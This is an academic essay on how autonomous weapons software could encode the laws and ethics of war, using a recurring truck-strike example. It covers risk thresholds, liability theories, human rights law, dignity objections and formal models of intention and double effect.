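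The change may make little difference to a human commander, since both versions have him act on the information he has and neither gives a percentage. It matters more for a program, which needs an instruction for the value "undecided". The old manual gave none. Under the new one, "undecided" means "protected", and the attack can go ahead only if positive information changes that value.

The flagged people in the base-rate example, who are as likely to be civilians as fighters, would surely count as doubtful under the British, French and American versions alike. If the probability that someone was a fighter were 95%, lawyers might disagree, and at 99.9% most would probably accept the attack. A programmer has to choose a figure between these extremes. The ethical governor, for example, includes a certainty threshold set before each mission. The British and French concern for troops supports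 a lower figure when soldiers are in danger. When no soldiers are relying on a drone, holding fire risks only equipment, so its users have less excuse for acting on weak evidence.

In the truck case the person is not the target, and the presumption affects how he counts in the proportionality calculation. If there is a 40% chance that he is a civilian, software that uses expected values would count his death as 0.4 of a civilian death. It should count as a whole one, because the law presumes that he is a civilian.

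### Absolute bans and small risks

Choosing any figure creates a problem for someone who considers the ban absolute. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), argue that absolutist theories cannot cope with risk. Applied to attacks in war, their argument runs as follows:

1. Killing a protected person is wrong, however much good it would do.
2. An attacker can almost never be certain that an attack will not kill one.
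3. The ban must therefore cover either every risk of such a killing or only risks above some limit.
4. If it covers every risk, it forbids nearly every attack.
5. If it covers only risks above a limit, each attack in a series can stay within the limit while the series as a whole exceeds it.
6. Anyone who carries out every attack in the series carries out the series.

Lines 5 and 6 imply that the ban permits each part of something that it forbids as a whole. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of killing a protected person, and a force makes 100 independent attacks at exactly that risk. The chance that at least one of them kills a protected person is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even two attacks exceed the limit, with a combined risk of 1.99%.

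An absolutist who gives the killing of a protected person infinite negative value must still ban every action that might cause it, because even a 1% chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

In Jackson and Smith's example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot him. If the probability that he is guilty is above the limit, shooting him is permitted, and it seems to be required because it would save ten people. Now add a second skier who threatens another ten. The probability that each man is guilty may be just above the limit, while the probability that both are guilty is below it. The rescuer then ought to shoot each of them but ought not to shoot both. The example has to involve duties because two acts are often permitted separately but not together, as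 when a guest may take either of the last two slices of cake but not both.

A limit on risk also has to be independent of the attack's benefits. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that if some amount of good outweighs a small risk of violating a duty, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk, and the ban stops being absolute. Barrington's solution, "Filtered Maximization", gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter acts before considering how much good they do. This extends the structure of a filter placed before scoring to risk. It stops larger benefits from justifying more risk, but someone still has to decide whether to apply the filter to one attack or to the whole series.

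IHL is less strict than line 1, because it leaves incidental deaths to the proportionality rule. The problem still arises for direct attacks, because any target may be misidentified. To test the replies on the truck case, suppose the force has its own stricter rule, which forbids any strike that would kill a protected person. The person seems to have walked out of range, and the weapon now estimates a 1% risk of killing them, which is exactly the limit.

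### Judging each act alone

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that constraints protect individuals, so the rescuer should judge the evidence against each skier separately instead of adding up risks across different people. On their view, the rescuer may shoot both skiers if the evidence against each is good enough, even though the chance that both are guilty is lower.

For the truck, the weapon would apply the rule to only this person and this strike. The rule allows the attack, and would still allow it if the weapon had already made 99 such attacks. It is easy to program because it needs no memory of earlier attacks. It also treats people equally, since nobody loses protection because of what happened at another house.

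A commander who orders 100 such attacks knows that he will probably kill at least one protected person, yet the rule does not require him to reconsider. The reply may be right that no individual has grounds to complain about the total, but the total still seems to give the commander a reason to send fewer weapons.

If the weapon flies over the same house every day and puts the same person at a 1% risk each time, his total risk after 100 days is 63%. A rule meant to protect individuals has to combine these risks, so the weapon would need to keep a record of his past exposure after all.

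### A risk budget for the operation

The commander could instead set a limit for the whole operation. A 1% limit on the total risk over 100 attacks would allow each attack a risk of only about 0.01%. Or the weapons could share the 1%, so that one attack with a 0.8% risk leaves about 0.2% for all the rest. Engineers set similar limits on risk for some systems that learn.

Under the even division, the strike on the truck is a hundred times too risky, so the weapon has to wait or turn back. Under the common budget, whether it may strike depends on what other weapons have already done. A weapon might be allowed to strike the first truck of the day but not an identical one in the evening, although the people beside each truck have the same claim to protection. A weapon out of contact cannot determine how much of the budget remains, so the commander would have to give it a fixed share before launch.

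The budget's effect also depends on what counts as one operation, because a commander who has used it up can declare a new operation the next morning. A budget for the entire war would prevent this, but it would allow so little for each attack that it would come close to forbidding all of them. The budget solves the arithmetical problem within whatever period someone chooses, but it cannot justify the choice of period.

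### Limits relative to the evidence

Another reply questions what the ban forbids. Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* discusses the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that what someone ought to do depends on the available evidence and not simply on how things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the need for such a view with an example by Frank Jackson. A doctor can give her patient a drug that will very probably relieve a minor skin complaint but not cure it. Of two other drugs, one would cure him and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though one of the others would in fact be better.

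An evidence-relative ban might forbid attacking anyone unless the evidence justifies concluding that he is not protected. This resembles the law, which judges attackers by the information available to them and by what they should have recognised. An attacker who made every feasible check and was unavoidably mistaken would not have broken such a ban.

Under this rule, the source of the weapon's 1% estimate matters in the truck case. Watching the person walk away provides evidence about him in particular. A statistic that 99% of people near such trucks are fighters does not, and many would deny that it justifies treating him as a fighter. If another minute of watching would settle the matter without losing the truck, the weapon should keep watching, because the duty to verify requires whatever is feasible.

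But a ban tied to the weapon's own evidence would give forces a reason to use poor sensors. A weapon with worse sensors could recognise fewer people as protected, so fewer of its attacks would count as breaches. The evidence therefore has to include what the force could reasonably have obtained, for example by fitting a better camera or sending a different weapon.

A hundred justified attacks, each with a 1% chance of killing a protected person, still have a 63% chance of killing at least one. But the commander who sends the weapons has that figure before the first launch, and his decision to send a hundred should be judged partly on it.

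## What changes when the constraint is an individual's right

If a person has a right not to be killed, a force that kills her without justification wrongs her, even if it killed fewer people this month than last. Her complaint doesn't depend on the total number of deaths a commander expects from a hundred attacks.

A programmer could write the ban on killing civilians with either idea in mind. Suppose a force plans to bomb an enemy gun battery tomorrow and expects to kill five civilians who live beside it. Its software predicts that the battery's commander would desert if a weapon killed his civilian brother today. The bombing would then be unnecessary.

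- As a general duty, the ban tells the force to keep the number of civilians it kills as low as possible. One is fewer than five, so the weapon attacks the brother.
- As an individual claim, the ban applies to each person separately: for every person x, ¬lost(x) ∧ ¬waived(x) → F attack(x). The brother has neither lost his claim nor waived it, so the program forbids attacking him.

The philosopher Robert Nozick called the first approach a "utilitarianism of rights", because it treats violations as a quantity to minimise. The second has the same form as the rule about people *hors de combat* in the section on deontic logic. A right also limits the exceptions. Only something that x did can make lost(x) true, and only x's agreement can make waived(x) true, as when a soldier calls in artillery fire on his own position. The value of the target cannot make either one true, and neither can an order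 declaring everyone in a district hostile.

An individual's right can be a threshold constraint rather than an absolute one, but overriding the right is different from the person losing it. A gunman who opens fire on a crowd loses his right not to be shot, whereas a bystander whom rescuers kill to save a city keeps hers, and her family can still demand an explanation and compensation. A program should therefore record the two outcomes under different labels. If both were logged as "not protected", investigators couldn't tell from the log who is still owed an explanation or compensation.

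The truck case shows that the content of the claim also matters. Suppose the person is a civilian taking no part in the fighting. He forfeits no rights by standing next to a truck, so if his claim is not to be killed, the strike infringes it. IHL protects him more narrowly, by prohibiting attacks directed at him and leaving his incidental death to the proportionality rule. A program built on rights must either be stricter than the law or treat each incidental death as a justified override.

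### Two accounts of liability to attack

Moral theories of war disagree about how people lose the right not to be attacked. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, sets out the view Michael Walzer defended in 1977 and then argues against it. Walzer holds that soldiers lose the right by fighting, even if they have done nothing wrong, because they pose a danger to others. Soldiers on both sides may therefore kill each other, whichever side started the war, and Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers. Civilians keep the right because they pose no danger. In practice, on this view, combatant status exposes someone to attack, much as it does in IHL.

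McMahan points out that soldiers can have combatant status without endangering anyone. If an aggressor attacks an army that has not mobilised and has no plans for war, the soldiers asleep in its barracks pose no threat. Their willingness to fight if attacked does not distinguish them from the many civilians who would do the same.

McMahan also doubts that posing a danger is enough to lose the right. Walzer himself gives the example of a bank robber who shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun. The robber cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer thinks soldiers are different, since their state coerces and persuades them into fighting. McMahan replies that coercion may excuse a soldier who fights in an unjust war but cannot make his killings permissible.

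McMahan's alternative makes people liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, and he defends it with an invented case. A villain drugs a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to try to kill you. The villain has since had an accident and is on a respirator, unable to stop her. You can shoot her, or you can escape in the villain's car, but the only battery available for the car is powering his respirator, so taking it would kill him. McMahan thinks that if you must kill one of them, it should be the villain, because he is responsible for the threat even though he threatens nobody himself. He even holds that you may not kill the woman to save yourself, and admits that this runs against common sense.

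In McMahan's sense, a person can be responsible without being to blame. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is responsible for the danger she creates, because she chose to drive. Nearly all soldiers on an unjust side are therefore responsible to some degree, though less so if they acted from ignorance or under coercion. In the 1991 war against Iraq, McMahan thinks, coalition forces could justifiably inflict as much harm on the volunteers of the Republican Guard as was necessary to stop them, but may have had to accept greater risks to themselves to spare conscripts whom the regime had forced into the desert.

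Some civilians are liable too. In 1954, executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala, and McMahan considers them at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers. By the same reasoning, a civilian who knowingly programmed an autonomous weapon for an unjust war might be liable, even if he never went near the front.

A program applying each account would need different facts about a possible target.

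| Fact | Walzer | McMahan |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he is a combatant | needed, and usually decisive | needed only as evidence |
| Whether he has surrendered or is disabled | needed | needed |
| Whether his side has a just cause | irrelevant | needed |
| Whether the attacker's side has a just cause | irrelevant | needed |
| What he contributed to the threat | irrelevant once his status is known | needed |
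| Whether someone coerced or deceived him | irrelevant | needed, to set the degree of responsibility |
| How much force would stop the threat | needed | needed |

Victor Tadros's *Duty and Liability* (2012) summarizes McMahan's later book as setting four conditions for liability. The threat must wrongfully harm someone, the person must be responsible for creating it, and killing him must be necessary and proportionate. Tadros thinks the responsibility condition excludes too many people from liability. Seth Lazar's *The Morality and Law of War* illustrates the condition with a child soldier who is drugged and has a gun to his head. The child poses a threat but might not be liable, and a camera cannot establish whether he is acting freely.

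On Walzer's account, the weapon may kill the person beside the truck if he is an enemy fighter who has not surrendered. If he is a civilian or is surrendering, he keeps his right not to be killed. This is true regardless of who sent the weapon.

On McMahan's account, whether the weapon may strike depends first on whether its users' war is just. If it is not, an enemy soldier defending his country against them keeps his right not to be attacked, as does the truck's crew, so with rare exceptions the weapon may not strike. If the war is just, the users will seldom know how responsible a particular person is, and McMahan advises them to presume that enemy combatants are responsible and that civilians are not. A weapon on the just side would therefore choose nearly the same targets under both accounts. It might have to wait longer before attacking a conscript, but waiting is less of a sacrifice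 than it would be for a human soldier, because only the machine is at risk.

Almost all the practical difference therefore comes from one value, "our cause is just". No sensor could determine this value, and any force that launched the weapon would set it to "yes".

McMahan's account faces a further difficulty in the truck case. *Justification and Liability in War* reports an objection from Uwe Steinhoff. Soldiers in a just war also endanger innocent people, so McMahan's criterion seems to make them liable too, which would restore the equality between combatants that he denies. In the truck case, the force that sends the weapon endangers an innocent civilian bystander. One possible answer is that someone who is justified in imposing a risk does not become liable by imposing it. The program would then have to work out whether the strike is justified before it could determine liability.

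It is also hard to say how much responsibility makes a person liable to attack. If a little is enough, taxpayers and voters in an unjust state are liable, but if it takes a lot, many conscripts are not, and a just war may become impossible to fight. McMahan answers that liability comes in degrees, so a voter may be liable to economic sanctions even though killing her would be wholly disproportionate to her small share of responsibility. This helps in the extreme cases, but a programmer would still have to decide what share of responsibility makes killing proportionate, and McMahan offers no number.

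### Why McMahan would not make his account the law

McMahan calls his account the "deep morality" of war and says that the laws of war must differ from it. Most soldiers believe their own cause is just, so if the law let the just side kill civilians who bear responsibility for the unjust war, both sides would claim that permission.

Punishment raises similar problems. If merely fighting in an unjust war were a crime, no court could fairly try every member of a defeated army. The winners would declare their own war just and present their revenge as punishment. Soldiers who expected prison would also have a reason not to surrender, which would prolong the fighting. McMahan would therefore punish only breaches of rules that bind both sides equally.

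Such rules also depend on reciprocity. Each side benefits if both spare civilians, and a breach by one tends to release the other from the rule. So even when deep morality might permit an attack on a civilian, whoever is considering it has to weigh the damage it would do to the convention. McMahan accepts that morality could still require the breach, but he warns that people easily deceive themselves in such cases.

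Walzer objects that soldiers will not obey rules merely because they are useful, and that the rules have to match soldiers' sense of what is right. McMahan thinks the ban on attacking civilians already matches that sense. He also says that armies mostly obey the ban on poison gas because everyone would be worse off without it. He admits he does not know what to say if soldiers would obey the conventions only by mistaking them for deep morality.

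A machine can follow a rule without believing in it, so this worry does not apply to its software. There is still reason for caution because, as Waldron (2018) argues in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, laws of war have to be workable amid fear, confusion and violence. Software has no fear, but confusion can still affect it, and it is much easier to establish that someone is a combatant than to establish his share of responsibility for a war.

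McMahan gives deep morality one practical task, guiding individual conscience. He thinks people should seriously consider whether a war is just and refuse to fight unless they are confident that it is. A weapon that applies the neutral rules perfectly will apply them in an unjust war too. The people who launch it can still refuse, but they may be far fewer than the soldiers it replaces.

### Human rights law on killing

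Individuals already have a legal right to life under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits the arbitrary deprivation of life. States may not suspend this right in an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the covenant, interpreted the article in its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. Such comments carry considerable weight but do not bind states as a treaty does.

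The committee says this right is not absolute, since some killings are not arbitrary. Outside the conduct of hostilities, the state may take life intentionally only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. For example, police may not shoot an escaping prisoner who endangers nobody.

IHL has no such requirement for combatants, who are lawful targets even when asleep. According to Heyns (2017), a South African jurist and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, IHL lets commanders target categories of people by status or conduct, while human rights law requires them to identify specific individuals who pose an immediate lethal threat. The human rights test is closer to the individual claim described above, because the reason for killing someone has to be a fact about that person at that moment. But the test concerns the threat and not responsibility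 for it, so it would apparently permit shooting the woman with the device in her brain.

The committee holds that Article 6 continues to apply to the conduct of hostilities and that human rights law and IHL are complementary. Lethal force that complies with IHL and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary", while attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and failures of precaution or proportionality breach both bodies of law. During combat, then, IHL mostly determines what the right to life requires. When soldiers act as police, for instance on a patrol in occupied territory, the stricter human rights test usually applies.

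Suppose an armed truck is parked in an occupied town where soldiers are keeping order. An autonomous weapon must hold fire unless someone is about to use the truck's gun, even if the person beside the truck belongs to an enemy militia. The same strike might be lawful on a battlefield a few kilometres away. The weapon would therefore need a setting for "hostilities" or "law enforcement", and people would have to choose it, because the right setting depends on the nature of the operation. If the weapon drifted from the front line into the town, it would still be set for hostilities.

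The comment also gives states duties that no targeting program could fulfil. States should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and whether they considered less harmful alternatives, and they must investigate suspected violations. Heyns divides the right to life into two parts, the ban on arbitrary killing and accountability when it happens. Human Rights Watch adds the right to a remedy, which obliges states to prosecute serious violations. A targeting log could help states meet these duties, provided they let investigators see it.

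The committee's position on aggression is surprisingly close to McMahan's. A state whose aggressive war causes deaths violates Article 6, apparently even if its soldiers comply with IHL. The state commits this violation, so it does not make ordinary soldiers criminals.

The committee says states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant law. This requires proof of compliance but does not ban the weapons. At the CCW talks in December 2021, several states objected to including human rights law in the group's report, arguing that the convention deals only with armed conflict.

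### The argument from dignity

A weapon might pass every test described so far and still, according to some critics, wrong the people it kills. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether machines can target properly from whether they should hold the power of life and death over people. His answer to the second, put together from this article and from passages that Heller quotes, runs roughly as follows:

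1. Every person has a right to dignity as well as a right to life.
2. Respect for dignity requires that a human being who can grasp the gravity of killing decides afresh each time whether to use force against a person.
3. When a fully autonomous weapon kills, no human being has made that decision about the victim, and the machine cannot grasp its gravity.
4. The weapon's users have therefore treated the victim as an object eligible for mechanised targeting.
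5. The killing violates the victim's dignity, even if the weapon was more accurate than a soldier.

The argument does not cover weapons under what Heyns calls meaningful human control. He also suggests that a weapon that uses facial recognition to find a particular man may not count as fully autonomous if little time passes between launch and attack, because a person has already chosen him as the target.

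In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejects line 3. He argues that autonomous weapons do not decide anything but carry out rules that people have given them, so whoever chose the targeting rules has decided to kill. A defender of Heyns can reply that this person decided about a class of targets and never considered the victim.

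Heller answers that the same is true of older weapons. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. Soldiers using barrage fire aim at an area, and bomber crews at 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below. He argues that if line 2 is right, much of modern warfare also violates dignity.

This reply shows that the argument may rule out more than its supporters want, but it does not refute line 2. Long use does not make a practice acceptable, and someone who holds line 2 could conclude that barrage fire also wrongs its victims. The comparison with barrage fire is more effective against a general complaint about impersonal killing than against the objection to handing over the choice of victim.

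A second version of the argument concerns the victim's experience. Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer greater psychological harm when machines do the killing. Heller points out that this evidence concerns drones with human pilots, and that someone under a falling bomb cannot know whether a person or a program released it. Some victims might even prefer to be killed by a machine. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that the victim of a human killer also suffers the anguish of knowing that the killer could take pity and does not.

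Much also depends on what dignity is, and Sharkey (2018) examines several accounts. If it is a worth that every human being has permanently, as Heyns's argument requires, no weapon can take it away, and the complaint must be that the weapon's users failed to respect it. If it means living and dying in decent conditions, a quick death from an accurate machine might be more dignified than a slow one from a badly aimed rifle.

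It applies only indirectly to the truck case, because the weapon targets a vehicle and not the person beside it. The Red Cross proposal also draws this distinction. But the truck may have a crew, and the strike would kill them without anyone having considered them. A supporter of line 2 would have to explain why aiming at the vehicle makes that acceptable.

### The argument from right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that no finite list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows formal rules will sometimes make moral mistakes that a good person would not. This objection applies more strongly to hand-written rules than to software that learns from examples of human judgement.

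Their other objection would survive even if the machine never made a mistake:

1. Killing in war should be done for the right reasons, such as the target's liability or the need to protect others.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration as a reason, which requires something like a belief about what counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot kill for the right reasons.
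5. So there is always a moral reason against letting it make decisions about life and death, whatever its results.

Purves and colleagues support line 1 with the example of a soldier who joins up because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet most people would object to sending him. A machine doesn't hate anyone, so their example of a sociopathic soldier is a closer comparison. He also obeys the rules, but he doesn't respond to moral reasons at all. Armies cannot screen out every such person, but a policy of recruiting many of them would be disturbing. Purves and colleagues think an army of autonomous weapons would resemble that policy.

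Heller's point about instruments also applies here. Nobody asks whether a rifle has the right reasons, and the officer who launches an autonomous weapon may have excellent ones. This seems the best reply to line 4, at least where the officer knows enough about the likely targets. It is weaker if the weapon searches a wide area for days, because the officer's reasons for launching it may have little to do with the person it eventually kills.

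Purves and colleagues also accept an awkward consequence of their argument. Their objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from children, because it would select its victims without reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine. They add that the smarter mine might still be the better choice, since it would spare the children.

### The idealised soldier

Heller's broader charge is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he decides to do. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased, and in a firefight few reflect on the gravity of killing. Killing from a distance does not always weigh on them afterwards either. Heller cites studies that found far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat, although a person can take killing seriously without developing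 a disorder.

The charge is fair against anyone who demands perfection only from machines, but Heyns writes that the real comparison is with human beings in the same situation. He would still scrutinize machines more closely than he would the average soldier.

Heller also predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than people do, but some of his evidence for this is thin. To show that machines can recognise uniforms as well as people can, he cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. Consumer products, unlike soldiers, are not camouflaged. And in the earlier base-rate example, an error rate of about 5% meant that half the people flagged as fighters were civilians.

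The arguments from dignity and right reasons would still apply even if the prediction were correct, because neither depends on soldiers behaving well. Schieman, replying to Arkin's version of the comparison, argues that soldiers who break the law were nearly always able to understand what it required of them. He considers this ability morally important even when they fail to use it well. It gives others a basis for blaming the soldier and demanding that he justify himself. Its value to the victim is less clear, because she might reasonably prefer a machine that spares her to a soldier who understands the law and shoots her anyway.

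Purves and colleagues accept that their objection to weapons that cannot act for the right reasons can be outweighed. In a passage Heller quotes, they say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well justify using such weapons. Their objection is therefore a threshold constraint, though they give no figure for the threshold. Heyns allows no such trade-off, arguing that if machines should not hold the power of life and death, armies should not use fully autonomous weapons even if they target properly.

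## Telling intended harm from side effects

Purves and colleagues object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. A few rules of war also concern reasons, but they are less demanding because they only forbid acting for certain wrong reasons.

### Rules that depend on a purpose

The terror ban in Article 51(2) applies only where frightening civilians is the "primary purpose" of the violence. Almost any explosion near a village frightens its residents, so their fear alone does not show a breach. Because the purpose must be primary, a program would have to rank the purposes of an attack as well as list them. In the Galić case, the appeal judges held in 2006 that terror need not be the only purpose, and that prosecutors need not prove the attacks caused terror. Judges may infer the purpose from the nature, manner, timing and duration of the attacks. The ICRC's casebook lists indiscriminate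 bombardment as one of the principal methods of terror. As with denying quarter, checking strikes one at a time could miss a pattern of such attacks.

Perfidy also depends on purpose. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. A crew that sincerely raises a white flag and changes its mind a minute later had no such intent when it raised the flag, although the flag looked the same as one raised as a trick. Camouflage and decoys remain lawful because they don't exploit the enemy's trust in legal protection.

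Two versions of the truck case show how much can depend on the aim. In both, the strike kills the person beside the truck, a civilian who takes no part in the fighting.

- In the side-effect version, the force wants to destroy the truck. It would be just as satisfied if the civilian walked away first.
- In the terror version, the force wants to frighten the village, and it chooses this civilian because everyone will see him die. It has no interest in the truck.

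Two strikes can use the same weapon and cause the same explosion and the same civilian death. A strike that kills the civilian as a side effect may be lawful, depending on proportionality and precautions, but one that kills the civilian to spread terror is unlawful whatever the military advantage, because the attacking force has made a civilian the object of attack.

### Double effect and double intention

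The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, draws the same distinction in ethics. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, set out conditions under which an act with both good and bad effects is permissible:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad ones by some minimum amount.
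3. The agent intends only the good effects.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the act.

They leave the fifth condition out of their software because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which is hard to compute. They also cite experiments in which people's answers to moral dilemmas followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical views or background.

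In the side-effect version, the strike meets the first four conditions if destroying the truck is valuable enough. In the terror version, it fails the fourth because the civilian's death is what frightens the village.

Michael Walzer thought the doctrine too lenient, since a force can satisfy it while doing nothing to spare the civilians it expects to kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he therefore requires two intentions. Soldiers must aim only at the legitimate target, and they must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at greater risk to themselves. In one of his examples, from the First World War, soldiers clearing cellars with grenades could shout a warning first. This gave civilians a chance to come out but exposed the soldiers to fire from any enemy troops inside.

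The intention to reduce harm is easier to check than the intention to hit only the target, because it shows in the options a force rejects. Suppose a strike from a distance has a 60% chance of killing a civilian. Moving closer would cut this to 10% but add a 20% chance of losing the weapon to enemy fire. A program can list both options, and investigators can later see which one it chose.

Walzer sets the limit on risk roughly where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Soldiers clearing cellars may reach that limit quickly. A force that risks only a cheap drone can go much further before reaching it, so Walzer's version requires accepting more risk with an unmanned weapon than with troops. The ethical governor's designers cite this principle.

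### Deleting the victim from the plan

A program that applies the doctrine has to distinguish a means from a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do this in a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation, which also tracks how events change facts over time. The test for whether a harm is a means to some later good effect works as follows:

1. The program proves from its information that both the harm and the good effect will occur.
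2. It lists every person and object named in the statement of the harm.
3. It deletes every formula that mentions any of them.
4. It tries again to prove the good effect. If it can't, the harm counts as a means.

In their simple example, someone throws a stone at a window. The window would not break without the stone, so throwing it is a means of breaking the window.

The researchers tested the software on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. Someone can save them by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, or by pushing the third person in front of it. The software approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the condition that harm must not be the means to the good outcome. The logical checks took just over a second in total, but each scenario had fewer than forty formulas, and a weapon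 would need far more.

In the side-effect version of the truck case, the statement "the civilian is dead" names only the civilian. When every formula about him is deleted, the program can still prove that the strike destroys the truck, so his death is not a means. In the terror version, the program can no longer prove that the village is frightened after the deletion, so his death is a means.

The terror strike fails the test however the programmers score the village's fear. If the score is positive, the death is a means to a good effect. If it is negative, the weapon intends a bad effect. If it is zero, the weapon intends no good effect, and the formal version requires at least one.

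The test can also delete too much. Suppose the civilian drove the truck to the house an hour ago, and the program's only record of the truck's location mentions him. Without that record, the program can no longer prove that the strike will destroy the truck. The test then counts the civilian's death as a means, although only his driving was useful to the attackers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is far from perfect and becomes unintuitive when the two events share objects. The logic also cannot handle uncertainty, so the program cannot represent a 60% chance that the civilian dies.

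The program also needs a way to determine what the weapon intends. In the simulations, the agent believes that it ought to save the two people, and the software infers that it intends to. For a weapon, the software could infer the intention from the mission order. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that intentions cannot always be worked out from what an agent values. Most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach.

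### Guaranteeing the outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) derives an agent's intentions from what the agent values and what it believes it can affect. The paper's model of the world has variables, such as whether the truck is destroyed, and equations for how each variable depends on others. The agent has a utility for each possible outcome and probabilities for how the world works. EU is the agent's expected utility.

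An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing action *a* if two conditions hold:

- EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with O fixed at the values *a* would give it), for at least one alternative action *b*.
- No smaller set of variables meets the first condition.

When an agent intends to affect a set of variables by doing *a*, it also intends to affect each variable in the set. If those outcomes were guaranteed in advance, the agent would have no remaining reason to prefer *a*. The definition uses sets because an agent may have two reasons, either of which would be enough. For example, a bomber who wants two people dead, and would plant the bomb for either death alone, would still plant it if only one death were guaranteed.

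An agent intends a particular value, such as death rather than survival, only if it also considers that value possible and no other possible value would be better for the agent. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that achieving the aim is worth 10, the civilian's death counts as −4, and the strike itself counts as −1. Striking then scores 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 in both versions, and holding fire scores 0. The civilian's death would frighten the village, but that fear has value only in the terror version. The table gives the score for holding fire when one outcome is guaranteed to happen even without a strike.

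| Outcome guaranteed | Score if the aim is to destroy the truck | Score if the aim is to frighten the village |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The truck is destroyed | 10 | 0 |
| The civilian dies | −4 | 6 |
| The village takes fright | 0 | 10 |

A score of 5 or more means the weapon intends the outcome. In the side-effect version, it intends only the truck's destruction. In the terror version, it intends both the fear and the death, even though the death lowers its score. An agent can therefore intend a harm it would prefer to avoid.

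The result depends on which alternatives the designer includes, and holding fire has to be one of them. If every alternative were a strike that would also kill the civilian and frighten the village, guaranteeing his death would change nothing, so his death would not count as intended.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. It says that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. With the numbers in the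 table, this test gives the same verdicts for both versions of the truck case.

The two definitions differ when chance affects the outcome. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a program recommends videos and gains when the user keeps watching. The best result for the program is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the program cannot cause this. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends this result and not the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

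Ward and colleagues correct this by also fixing the circumstances in which the agent causes the outcome, and by using the smallest sets of outcomes and circumstances that pass the test. Suppose that on one day in ten a collapsing wall would kill the civilian whatever the weapon did. Even in the terror version, the weapon does not intentionally cause his death on that day. No one can know before launch whether the wall will collapse, so a check made then has to cover the other nine days as well.

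### Redescribing the harm

Both definitions depend on how a designer divides the world into variables. Suppose the designer of the terror weapon adds a variable for whether the blast strikes the civilian. The strike causes his death, and the sight of it causes the fear. Guaranteeing only his death now leaves the village calm and gives a score of −4, while guaranteeing that something strikes him gives 6. The weapon therefore intends to strike him but not to kill him, although the world and the plan have not changed.

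Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also find that intention depends on the model, using a version of the trolley problem where the trolley stops because it hits a man. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person who diverts the trolley intends only the collision, but if a single variable covers both, he intends the death as well. They suggest using a single variable if the person cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This dependence is awkward for a legal check, because someone who wants to evade the law could design the model.

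Philosophers faced this problem before programmers did. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a bomber who wants to demoralise the enemy needs civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they revived afterwards, his plan would still have worked, so on a narrow reading of intention he does not intend their deaths.

Warren Quinn replied that an agent commits this wrong, even without intending to kill, if he deliberately involves people in something harmful to them because their involvement serves his purpose. The force in the terror version needs the civilian to be there and the explosion to hit him, while the force in the side-effect version gains nothing from his presence.

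Deleting the civilian works better here than guaranteeing his death, because "he is struck" and "he is dead" both refer to him, so removing him removes the fear in either case. A designer who prefers to guarantee outcomes could apply the test to every effect on a person's body, not only death. This also fits Article 51, which forbids making a civilian the object of attack, whether or not he dies.

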